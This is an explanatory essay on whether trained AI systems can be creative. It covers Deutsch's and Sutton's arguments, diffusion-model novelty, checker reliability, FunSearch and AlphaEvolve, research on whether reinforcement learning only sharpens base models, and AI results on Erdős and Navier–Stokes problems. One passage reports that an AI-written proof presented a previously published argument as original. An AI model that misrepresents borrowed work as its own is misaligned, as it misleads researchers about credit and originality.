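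An AGI could learn to win at chess too. It could also decide mid-game to play the most interesting continuation instead of the winning one, invent a new game, or refuse to play. A chess engine can't consider these options because its designers made it good at chess by leaving them out.

Deutsch concludes that objectives are ideas like any others. People guess at them, criticise them and change them as they go, so no fixed objective can guide the whole search. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", and only secondarily about turning a given motivation into actions. This goes further than the technical doubts about whether one number can represent every goal. Even if a number could represent everything a person wants now, Deutsch would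 say that the person may later think of something better.

Deutsch thinks reward and punishment damage this ability, and he blames them for early humans inventing almost nothing for hundreds of thousands of years, even though they could already think creatively. In his account, their cultures trained children to dread anything new, and people's only aim in life was to get the rewards and avoid the punishments. There is little direct evidence for this, because archaeologists can't observe how children were raised. Another possible explanation is that small, scattered groups lost inventions when the people who knew about them died. Deutsch grants that population size matters but denies that it has ever mattered most, citing the achievements of ancient Athens.

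He also argues that building an AGI that couldn't help playing chess would be as morally wrong as raising a child to be unable to choose a path in life. If he is right, that is a good reason not to build such an AGI, but it isn't evidence that building one is impossible.

A supporter of training can answer the engineering part of the argument by distinguishing a score that shapes a learner from one that the learner pursues in each decision. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, yet it produced people who take vows of celibacy. A fixed criterion shaped them, but they don't consult it when they decide how to live. Similarly, developers give a language model rewards during training, but the finished model usually receives none while it answers questions. Deutsch's chess example is a good objection to a machine that must maximise a score whatever it is doing, but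 a weaker one to a machine that a score has shaped.

The example also doesn't describe all of today's AI, since a chatbot can turn down a game of chess or suggest different rules. Deutsch could reply that its training causes this, but people's choices have causes too, and he accepts that an AGI could be a deterministic program. He also requires that nobody could prove, without running an AGI, what it would never think. That condition may be necessary, but it doesn't distinguish minds from other programs, because mathematicians have found very simple programs whose behaviour no general method can determine in advance.

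### An explanation of dark matter, made to order

Deutsch also rejects training on the grounds that developers can't specify which outputs to test for. Someone who commissions a program to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit can say exactly which outputs would be correct. In a passage from the Aeon essay quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he imagines commissioning a program to explain dark matter instead. The customer could give the programmers a list of acceptable explanations, but would have to solve the problem to write the list, so none of the explanations would be new.

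A contributor to the discussion replied that nobody needs such a list. A program could generate hypotheses at random, work out what each one implies and compare the results with the astronomical data. It would be slow, but making it faster is an engineering problem.

This works where a check can recognise a good answer that nobody has seen before. For example, a computer can verify each step of a formal proof without knowing in advance how the proof will go. So Deutsch's claim is too strong if it covers every kind of creative work. It is more convincing for explanations. Astronomers infer dark matter partly from stars in the outer parts of galaxies, which move too fast for the visible matter to hold them. A program could fit those observations perfectly by adding invisible matter to each galaxy in whatever places and amounts produce the observed speeds. That hypothesis would pass a check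 against the data but explain almost nothing.

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch says a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can change its details without spoiling it. The Greeks explained winter by the grief of the goddess Demeter, whose daughter had to spend part of each year in the underworld. A storyteller could replace the grief with anger, or Demeter with another god, and the story would explain winter just as well. The real explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted. This implies that Australia has summer while Greece has winter, and anyone who assumed a different tilt would get the seasons wrong. Deutsch's standard is a useful guide for people, but a computer can't yet calculate how well an arbitrary theory meets it.

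Developers could use people as the judges instead. In 2019, Deutsch imagined a vast internet project in which an AI improved by talking to human judges until it became an AGI. He objected that a program which keeps a judge unsure for longer isn't necessarily closer to being a person. Developers have since done something similar, though for a different purpose, by training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Deutsch told Sana that he writes perhaps twice as fast with these chatbots. He thinks they are going in a great direction, but one almost opposite to AGI.

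His objection correctly shows that high ratings don't guarantee creativity, because pleasing a judge and thinking are different abilities. But to show that training can't produce creativity, he would also need to rule out that a system becomes creative during training because creativity helps it earn high ratings.

### Minds that nobody designed

Evolution produced creative minds without testing for creativity. The Aeon essay dismisses evolutionary algorithms, programs that vary and select other programs, because the judges of the candidate programs would need the ability they were looking for. People in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that natural selection had no such judges. One added that a test only needs to give a little information about which candidates are better. He suggested starting with games such as Go and poker, and with simulated hunting and social manoeuvring.

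In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch doubts that anyone has achieved real evolution in a computer. He suspects that when a programmer uses an evolutionary algorithm to make a robot walk, much of the knowledge comes from the programmer, who chose the robot's built-in movements and how the candidate programs could vary. That is a sensible warning about interpreting such experiments, but it doesn't show that a better experiment would fail.

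By 2019 Deutsch was discussing whether people could make an AGI evolve from a population of ape-like AIs in a virtual world, and what would happen if they succeeded. He argues that a successful experiment would be the most immoral in history, because nobody knows how to reach that result without causing vast suffering. He adds that nobody knows how to stop the new minds from settling into a culture that suppresses new ideas. This is a serious objection to trying, but in making it Deutsch concedes that a mind could arise without a theory. That leaves the weaker claim that understanding is the only decent or practical way to make one.

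Deutsch's own account of human origins creates a difficulty for his position. He told Sana that creativity evolved because it helped people receive culture from one another, not because it helped them make discoveries. Someone who watches a neighbour make a fire can't copy every movement exactly, so they have to guess what each action is for. The same ability let people guess how the world works, but they hardly ever used it that way until much later.

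On this account, selection for imitation produced creativity as a by-product. Developers train language models to imitate what people write. A supporter of scaling could argue that at some point the best way to predict people's words is also to guess what they mean and why they say it, and that a model with enough training in prediction will learn to do this.

Deutsch could answer that early humans faced a different pressure, because they had only a few examples to learn from. When Söderström suggested in the same interview that an explanation lets a learner manage with fewer examples, Deutsch agreed. A language model is trained on trillions of tokens, so it may be able to predict well without guessing what anyone meant. The experiments with Othello moves and New York driving directions don't settle whether it can, since their results conflict. But neither possibility depends on the developers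 having a theory of creativity.

### Steam engines and smallpox

People can already build useful things they can't fully explain, such as trained neural networks. In the Aeon essay, Deutsch argued that no amount of improvement at their existing tasks could turn programs into an AGI.

*Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) supports Deutsch's view with evidence from AI systems of the time. One DeepMind system played several Atari games at a superhuman level, but it failed at Breakout, a bat-and-ball game, when researchers moved the paddle 3% higher. A player who understood why the ball bounces would have coped with the change. AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft, needed separate training for each character and map. Both systems had learned skills that worked only in a very narrow range of situations.

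This was good evidence about those systems but not about trained networks in general. GPT-6 Astra did well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which involve much bigger changes than moving a paddle. Its scores don't prove that it creates explanations, but anyone who now argues that training produces only brittle skills needs newer examples.

In technology, practice has sometimes come before theory. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first general analysis of heat engines in 1824, and the laws of thermodynamics came later still. But Newcomen did have an explanation of the force that moved his piston, even though he had no theory of heat. His engine filled a cylinder with steam and then cooled it, so that the steam condensed and the pressure of the atmosphere pushed the piston down. Scientists had worked out in the previous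 century that air has weight.

Vaccination is a clearer example of a technique that worked before anyone could explain it. Edward Jenner began vaccinating people against smallpox in 1796, more than half a century before scientists established that germs cause disease. He relied on the lucky observation that people who had caught cowpox didn't catch smallpox. In the Oxford Martin School essay, Deutsch compares building an AGI out of rewards and punishments to curing infectious diseases by balancing the bodily humours, the four fluids that doctors once held responsible for health. But Jenner prevented an infectious disease without knowing its cause. Still, nobody produced a second vaccine for people until Louis Pasteur treated rabies in 1885, guided by germ theory, which made it much easier to develop vaccines for other diseases.

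These cases count against a strict rule that theory must come first, but they fit a milder version of Deutsch's view, in which people without a theory need luck to find the right starting point. The dispute is over whether AI developers have already found theirs.

Deutsch argues that anyone who can produce creativity in a machine must first understand it. His maxim in *The Beginning of Infinity*, "if you can't program it, you haven't understood it," doesn't support this claim. It means only that anyone who really understands creativity could program it. When Sana's interviewers asked what progress towards AGI would look like, he said the sign would be a book or paper with a theory of what general intelligence is, not a machine. He would rather see that theory than the AGI itself. That is a reasonable preference for a physicist, but AGI could be built without such a theory.

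### One idea away from a chimpanzee

Deutsch is pessimistic about the field, but he doesn't think the missing theory has to be long. In the Oxford Martin School essay, he argues that humans can create explanations and other apes can't, so the information needed for this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He therefore finds it plausible that a single idea is missing, though it would be "one of the best ideas ever".

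The "few" genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees include about 35 million places where a single letter differs, which geneticists counted when they published the chimpanzee genome in 2005. At two bits a letter, that is almost nine megabytes, not counting longer stretches that only one species has. Most of the differences probably do nothing important, but there is room for a lot more than one idea.

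A contributor to *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* found a bigger gap in the argument. If intelligence needs four components, A, B, C and D, and chimpanzees have the first three, then humans need only D, which may take very little DNA to specify. But D would be no use to an engineer who had none of the others. The genetic argument shows at most that the last step from a chimpanzee to a person is short, and in 2012 nobody knew how to build chimpanzee-level intelligence.

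Language models may not lack the same thing that chimpanzees lack. They can write an essay about fruit, which no chimpanzee can do, but they would be no use for climbing a tree to pick some. Another contributor made a similar point about the AI of 2012, and guessed that combining what apes have with what AIs had then would be enough for human-level intelligence.

The last step might also involve no new kind of thinking. In 2009, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues dissolved brain tissue, counted the cell nuclei in small samples, and estimated that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons on average. That is close to the number expected for a primate brain of that size. A rodent brain with as many neurons would weigh around 35 kilograms, because larger rodent brains have larger neurons. Herculano-Houzel concluded that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain.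 By the same rule, a chimpanzee would have about 28 billion neurons, roughly a third as many as a person.

On this reading, evolution kept the brain's design, tripled the number of neurons and produced a species capable of physics and poetry, which is a strong precedent for scaling. OpenAI increased the number of parameters more than a hundredfold between GPT-2 and GPT-3 alone, though parameters and neurons can't be compared directly. The small genetic difference also fits this reading. In 2020, researchers put ARHGAP11B, a gene that only humans have, into marmoset fetuses, which grew a larger and more folded cortex. A few changes of that kind would account for the short stretch of DNA that Deutsch describes without containing any idea about how to think.

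But the number of neurons can't be the whole explanation. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. Its cortex has fewer neurons than ours. The number of cortical neurons could therefore explain the difference between elephants and people, but one study found that long-finned pilot whales have more of them than people do. A count also doesn't show how the neurons are connected or what they compute, so a new program could have appeared in a brain that was also getting bigger.

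Deutsch thinks that is roughly what happened, and that the new program came first. He argues that once our ancestors could guess the purpose of one another's actions, culture became so useful that it drove the evolution of larger memories. He told Patel that someone could probably run a human mind on an ape's brain by rewiring it neuron by neuron, because people never use all of their memory at once. He added that trying this would be highly immoral.

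The fossil record gives Deutsch some support. The oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old and predate most of the growth in our ancestors' brains. Deutsch also infers from the technology of *Homo erectus* that it had explanatory knowledge, and its brain averaged about two-thirds the size of ours. But capuchin monkeys sometimes break stones into similar sharp flakes by accident, so simple flakes are weak evidence that their maker understood anything. Later, more elaborate tools are better evidence, but brains had also grown by then, so it is hard to tell whether the program or the extra neurons came first.

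## Whether a system trained on examples can produce something both new and good

Deutsch thinks creative machines will require one of the best ideas ever, while Rich Sutton thinks ordinary language models lack something much simpler. Sutton's *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a talk recorded in 2026 for a meeting on AI in science and mathematics, starts with an old joke in which a reviewer calls a researcher's work both novel and good, then adds that the good parts aren't novel and the novel parts aren't good.

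Sutton says this describes generative AI, by which he means models that learn from examples to produce similar things. A language model's output depends on what it learned from its training text and on random choices between possible next words. Output that follows the text is good because people wrote good text, but it isn't new, while output that depends on chance is new but has no reason to be good. This doesn't matter for a summary, where anything new is an error. For a bedtime story, it is hard to tell whether the output is new, because the internet is too big for anyone to check how much the model borrowed.

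Science needs things that are both new and good, and Sutton says finding them takes three steps: variation, evaluation and selective retention. He credits this idea to Campbell, among others. Generative models already produce variety, but learning from examples gives them no way to judge their output as they run, so they can't keep the best of it. When someone asks for twenty pictures and picks one, that person does the evaluation and selection. Sutton adds that the variation must be partly blind, because finding something is a discovery only if you didn't already know where it was.

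Sutton's criticism is aimed at "ordinary" generative AI that doesn't evaluate its own output while it runs, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. He lists other AI systems that have found things both new and good, including AlphaGo, with its move 37, AlphaProof, which writes proofs a computer can check, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code is built around a language model, but Sutton allows that additions can take such a model beyond generative AI.

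### AlphaFold and the parking fine

AlphaFold, another example on Sutton's list, is harder to reconcile with his argument. It predicts the shapes of proteins, and the version that made it famous in 2020 learned mostly from shapes that laboratories had already measured. Its predictions of shapes that nobody had measured are often very accurate, even though it doesn't build thousands of candidates and test each one. It also estimates how reliable each prediction is, but it learned to do that from examples too.

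Sutton's argument is weak where it concludes that output is not new because it follows the data. A model can follow its data by copying an example or by using a rule the examples share. There are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another. A model that has seen a tenth of them and learned to carry can answer the rest correctly without copying or guessing.

The same point applies to combinations, which can be more creative than sums. A model that has learned to write about 1,000 subjects in 1,000 forms can produce a million pairings, most of which nobody has written. A sonnet about a parking fine, for example, could be both new and funny. Even if the pairing is random, the quality of the poem comes from what the model has learned about sonnets and parking fines. Boden calls this combinational creativity, and it doesn't require a search.

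Sutton's claim is easier to defend as a claim about reliability. The further a model goes beyond what its examples support, the less often its results are good, and without a test nobody knows which ones to keep.

The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* criticises Sutton for conflating models with systems. When a language model is connected to a compiler or a proof checker, the model supplies the variation in a system that has all three steps. The article concludes that Sutton is right about pretrained models on their own but wrong if he means to rule out language models as a route to discovery. The second conclusion seems correct, but the first is too generous to Sutton, because AlphaFold shows that learning from examples can sometimes be enough.

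### Where an image generator gets its new pictures

There is now a mathematical explanation of how some image generators make something new. Most image generators are diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove random noise added to pictures. To make a picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

Oddly, a network that did this perfectly would never make a new picture. The best possible guess at the clean picture behind a noisy one, *x*, is a weighted average of the training pictures (leaving out some rescaling):

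best guess = Σ *w*ᵢ × picture *i*, where *w*ᵢ is proportional to exp(−distance(*x*, picture *i*)² / 2σ²)

Here σ is the amount of noise. Suppose there are two training pictures, at squared distances of 4 and 6 from *x*. The nearer picture gets about 2.7 times the weight of the other if σ² is 1, and about 22,000 times the weight if σ² is 0.1. As the noise disappears, the average turns into one of the training pictures, and the network is only an inefficient way to store them.

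Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli of Stanford University proposed in 2024 that real networks make new pictures because of two limits. A convolutional network, a common design for images, works out each pixel from a small patch around it, and it uses the same rule everywhere in the picture. Kamb and Ganguli calculated the best guess a network with these limits can make. It is still a weighted average, but the average is calculated separately for each part of the picture, using patches from anywhere in any training picture. One corner can end up with a patch from one photograph and the next corner with a patch from another, as long as the patches fit together.

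Their simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. A perfect network could produce only those pictures, but one with the two limits can also produce patterns of black and white regions in which each pixel matches most of its neighbours.

Kamb and Ganguli then gave their formula and trained networks the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures. On several standard sets of small images, the formula typically accounted for more than 90% of the variation between pixels. The formula needed no training beyond matching its patch sizes to each network, so this is strong evidence that the theory describes what these networks do. It also explains why image generators have been bad at hands. Every patch of a six-fingered hand can look right, so a network that processes only patches can't detect the extra finger.

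The theory fit networks with attention less well, at about 77% on one set of images. Attention lets distant parts of a picture affect one another. Language models depend heavily on it, so the theory can't be assumed to apply to them. But the theory does give a clear exception to Sutton's rule, since the pictures are new as wholes and good in every patch. The six-fingered hand also shows why Sutton wants an evaluation step.

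### What a checker is worth

Suppose a model proposes solutions to a problem and 1 in 1,000 is right. In 10,000 tries it will produce about 10 right answers, which are of little use to anyone who has to find them by hand. A perfect checker would return only the right answers, so the model and checker together would never return a wrong one, even though 99.9% of the model's proposals are wrong.

Now suppose the checker passes 1% of wrong answers. There are about 9,990 of those, so about 100 get through along with the 10 right ones:

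share of returned answers that are right = 10 / (10 + 100) = 9%

More tries don't raise the share of right answers, because 100,000 of them would return about 100 right answers and 1,000 wrong ones. A checker that passed only 1 wrong answer in 1,000 would raise the share to about half. A better model that got 1 in 10 answers right would raise it to 92%, even with the original checker.

Really original ideas are likely to be rare among a model's guesses, so finding them takes an especially strict check. If one guess in a million is right, a checker that passes 1% of wrong guesses lets through about 10,000 of them for each right one. The Context suggests that mathematics and programming came first because checking answers there takes almost no effort. Expert reviewers are much less reliable as a check. Si and his colleagues found that AI-generated research ideas that had impressed reviewers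 did worse once people carried them out.

When a search builds on its own results, a flawed checker can let through more wrong answers than expected from these numbers. The search keeps answers that score well and generates similar ones, so if a wrong answer passes because of a flaw in the checker, the next round will contain more answers that pass for the same reason.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

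Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2023, combined a language model with a very good checker. It worked on problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to score, such as choosing as many points as possible from a grid without any three being in a line. People wrote the outline of a program, left one function for the model to improve, and wrote an evaluator to score the results. The system then repeated four steps:

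1. Pick a few high-scoring versions of the function from a store.
2. Show them to the language model in order of score and ask for a better one.
3. Run the new version, and throw it away if it crashes or breaks the rules.
4. Otherwise, add it to the store with its score.

The store kept programs in several separate groups. Every so often, the system emptied the worst half of the groups and restarted them with good programs from the others, so that the search wouldn't settle too early on one approach. A run could take around a million samples from the model. The model didn't have to be right often, as long as it occasionally gave the evaluator a program worth keeping.

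AlphaEvolve followed in 2025 and works much like FunSearch, but with stronger models. It can edit whole programs hundreds of lines long and work towards several scores at once. Its developers said it needs only thousands of samples, where FunSearch needed millions. When they gave the model the original program every time instead of the best versions so far, the results got worse. This supports Sutton's view that retention matters. The drop in samples suggests that the quality of the guesses matters a lot too, and better guesses come largely from learning from examples.

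Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, agree that outside constraints make AI more creative within a domain, but they argue that the understanding in those constraints comes from outside the system. That is true of FunSearch, since people chose the problem and wrote the evaluator. But scientists also rely on outside checks, since they don't control how their experiments turn out. Budd and Scarfe answer that people have good enough taste to set their own constraints, whereas AI systems need someone to provide them.

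Budd and Scarfe also disagree with Sutton about what is missing. He thinks generative models produce plenty of variety but can't judge it. They think current systems can often recognise a good solution but produce mediocre ones when they start from scratch. Both views could be right about different tasks, since a model may recognise a good solution of a familiar kind but be unable to judge a new kind.

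The computer scientist Kenneth Stanley, whose work Budd and Scarfe discuss, has a deeper objection to relying on clear objectives. He argues that the steps towards an ambitious result often look nothing like it, so a search that keeps only what scores well discards them. YouTube, for example, began as a video dating site, and it would have scored poorly in a search for dating sites. FunSearch's separate groups partly protect against this, but it still ranks every program by its score.

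### Does reinforcement learning add anything?

Sutton considers reinforcement learning a form of discovery. If he is right, a language model trained this way, with a program checking its answers, should be able to discover things. But Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that such training mostly makes models better at what they could already do.

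They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. If the chance of success on each try is *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A problem that a model solves 1% of the time will therefore almost always look impossible on one try, but the model has a 92% chance of solving it within 256. An invented case with two problems shows how training can raise one score and lower the other:

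| | Success per try, problem A | Success per try, problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before reinforcement learning** | 10% | 10% | 10% | almost 100% |
| **After** | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on one try, but the base models they were trained from overtook them as the number of tries grew. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more within 128 tries than its trained version. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 very hard problems that it had occasionally answered correctly, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

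Distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, did raise the score when models were given many tries. So the limit applied to how these models learned from their own attempts. Yue and colleagues left open whether longer training or more interaction with an environment could remove it.

Even given this result, reinforcement learning could still help a model produce something new, because a solution the base model can produce may be one that nobody has written down. If reinforcement learning raised a model's chance of producing a new proof from 1 in 10,000 tries to 1 in 10, that would count as "only sharpening" in this debate, even though the proof would be new to mathematicians.

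### When every attempt fails

A popular training method called GRPO helps explain the pattern. The model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt's credit is its reward minus the group's average. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average is 0.125, so the success gets +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. If all eight fail, every attempt gets 0 − 0 = 0 and the model learns nothing. Go programs that play against themselves avoid this problem, because one side wins however badly both play.

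Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*, point out that models learn nothing from the hardest problems in ordinary reinforcement learning, although those problems have the most to teach. To get round this, they gave the model a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near the edge of its ability, then applied reinforcement learning, and went through this process three times. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning left it half a point below. This fits what Yue and colleagues found about distillation, because the new methods came from a teacher.

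Other researchers have found that models can gain new abilities without a teacher. According to Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, researchers on a 2025 project called ProRL had already argued that longer training lets models solve problems that their base models cannot. Abdulsalam and colleagues ran a cleaner test by training a small model on an artificial language in which they could check every step. In one of their examples, "ae" can shrink to "c", and "bc" to "a". They first trained the model only on single steps like these, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to the right letter within a length limit too short to solve the harder problems one step at a time.

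The model learned to take shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". Before reinforcement learning, it had solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 tries each. Afterwards it could reliably solve problems like these within 16 tries. Abdulsalam and colleagues found similar shortcuts when they trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to simplify logic circuits. These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can build new procedures, although the procedures consist of steps the model could already perform. However, the base model's answers were limited in length, and it might have solved some of the problems if it had been allowed to write more.

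*KARL* (2026) also reports that training went beyond sharpening, for agents that gather information over many steps. The trained agents solved some prompts on which all earlier attempts had failed. Yue and colleagues had left open whether this kind of interaction with an environment could have that effect.

### The state of the dispute in late 2026

Recent evidence from ordinary mathematics and physics problems still mostly favours Yue and colleagues. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 publicly released models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Yang counted a problem as newly solvable only if the earlier version had finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong, and subtracted cases where the reverse happened. Such problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to the score on any of four test sets. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the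 length limit or from being right more often on problems the earlier version could sometimes solve. All 20 earlier versions could already reason at length, so the result may not hold for models that start without that ability.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) calls the answer "decisive" after a similar comparison, but that comparison used only 30 problems, so each one accounted for 3.3 percentage points of the score.

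In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a model whose score on 120 competition problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% after reinforcement learning. To find where in an answer the improvement came from, they let the base model write the answers but used the trained model's choice of token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and raised the score to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the improvement. Making the base model start with the word "Alright" alone produced 35% of the improvement.

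The mixture also solved more problems within 256 tries than the trained model (67.5% against 61.4%). So in this case the base model needed help with only a few decisions, and the full training had reduced its variety somewhat. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the base model's own first choice at those points, they recovered much less of the improvement. "Sharpening" is therefore an incomplete description, because the trained model made some choices that the base model would not have preferred.

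In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) best explain how both sides can be right. They trained small models on puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest but sometimes jams. Occasionally the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. For the locks in this test, the best policy is to try the key twice and then switch to the hammer.

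When the training games contained this switch in 1 of every 23 decisions after two failures, reinforcement learning usually taught it. When they contained it in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of the 90 runs learned it, and reinforcement learning made it even rarer. The researchers could predict which runs would succeed from the number of groups of attempts expected to include at least one that switched and won. A run with about 35 such groups had an even chance of success. But with four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the 1-in-232 switch.

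In runs where the model learned to switch to the new tool, it usually learned to do so for all nine pairs of obstacle and tool tested. In one run, the model never tried the new tool on one of the obstacles during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. So a model can learn to do something it has never tried if it has succeeded often enough at something similar.

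These models were tiny, with at most 85 million parameters, and nobody has shown that the same count works for the largest systems. But the count suggests how much extra training might achieve. The researchers estimate that a switch ten times rarer would need about ten times as much training to have the same chance of catching on. That is practical for a solution that a model finds once in a few thousand tries. If the model would find it only once in a trillion tries, somebody would first have to make it less rare, with a better base model, a teacher or easier problems that lead up to it.

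## What AI results in mathematics and science show

The experiments with keys and hammers tested tiny models on puzzles whose solutions the researchers already knew. Open problems in mathematics are a much harder test. Nobody has solved them, so a model can't have copied the answer, and a computer can often check whether the model's answer is right.

People can easily mistake a solved problem for an open one, though. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems from the large collection the mathematician Paul Erdős left (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that tracks these problems, pointed out that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the answers in published papers.

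Seven months later, an OpenAI model did settle one, disproving an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős's about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the result impressed the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had once tried to disprove the conjecture. Many bigger claims followed, and they differ a lot in how much people contributed and how well anyone has checked them.

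### What a computer check proves

Most of these claims rely on Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A small program called the kernel checks each step against basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

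Lean's kernel checks only that a proof establishes the statement as typed. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, but it excludes the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Leaving out that exception would make the typed statement false, and a subtler mistake could make it true but easy to prove. A person therefore has to confirm that the typed statement matches the original problem. Apart from that, Lean is a nearly perfect checker, so a model's bad proofs do little harm.

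### Sixty-eight problems on a fixed budget

Company announcements usually leave out failed attempts. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* criticized the company for not disclosing how many other problems it had tried.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, created a test that counts every failure. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe how Bloom picked 68 problems from the 652 still open on his site. He chose the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting, and only those whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can consult 476,000 mathematics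 papers dated up to 2022. It must prove or disprove the statement in Lean.

Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. This is better than it looks, because Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality before. Nobody knew a proof of any of the 68 in August, so Astra can't have memorised the two it found.

By 29 October, after about two months, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, a quarter of a set chosen for its difficulty. Many of the solutions came in a mass release of proofs by OpenAI. The total can't be compared with Astra's score because it includes solutions produced outside Epoch's test, which didn't have to keep to the test's budget.

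### Ten results with missing citations

Mathematicians who read Astra's ten August results found that some of the ideas were not new. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Stephen Miller says that a result about packing balls in very high-dimensional spaces depends on an argument he and a collaborator published in 2016. The AI-written proof presented the argument as original.

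Another result concerned groups, which are collections of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is called sofic if simpler groups can approximate it in a particular way, and mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic. Astra showed that at least one is not. The key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary."

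thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a report that two other models, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable, later proved in ordinary chat sessions that such groups exist. They had an advantage, because knowing that a problem has been solved, and which way, removes the need to look for a proof of the opposite. But their success suggests that part of the achievement was the choice, by people at OpenAI, of a problem within reach of current models.

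### Making a fluid blow up

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven "Millennium" problems. One is to prove whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Two of the four versions the institute accepts allow an outside force to stir the fluid.

A force makes the problem easier to attack, because the equations can be rearranged to give:

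force = acceleration + pressure gradient − effect of viscosity

Given any flow, one can calculate the force that would produce it, but it is hard to find a flow whose speed becomes infinite while that force stays smooth, because the terms on the right side of the equation must grow without limit and still cancel almost exactly. OpenAI's system found such a flow, a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti.

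OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that AI agents did the mathematics while people managed the search. The company says it began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Staff gave different versions of each problem to different groups of agents. Nearly 100 agents soon solved a related question about fluids without viscosity. Staff then moved agents from the other problems, showed them that solution, and passed the most useful findings from group to group. A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof 88 hours after the start.

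The approach also came from people, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Scientific American. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been using AI on closely related problems for nearly a year. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the pair's drafts, which they kept in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI said neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. At first it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but it later said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts. Outsiders can't check this, so they can't be sure how much of the idea was the system's own.

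The proof itself is better supported. Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, though Clay's review will take years. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper. Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

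In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. That would be a stronger result, but they hadn't yet released a data file needed to check a key step.

### 722 manuscripts and a hidden proof

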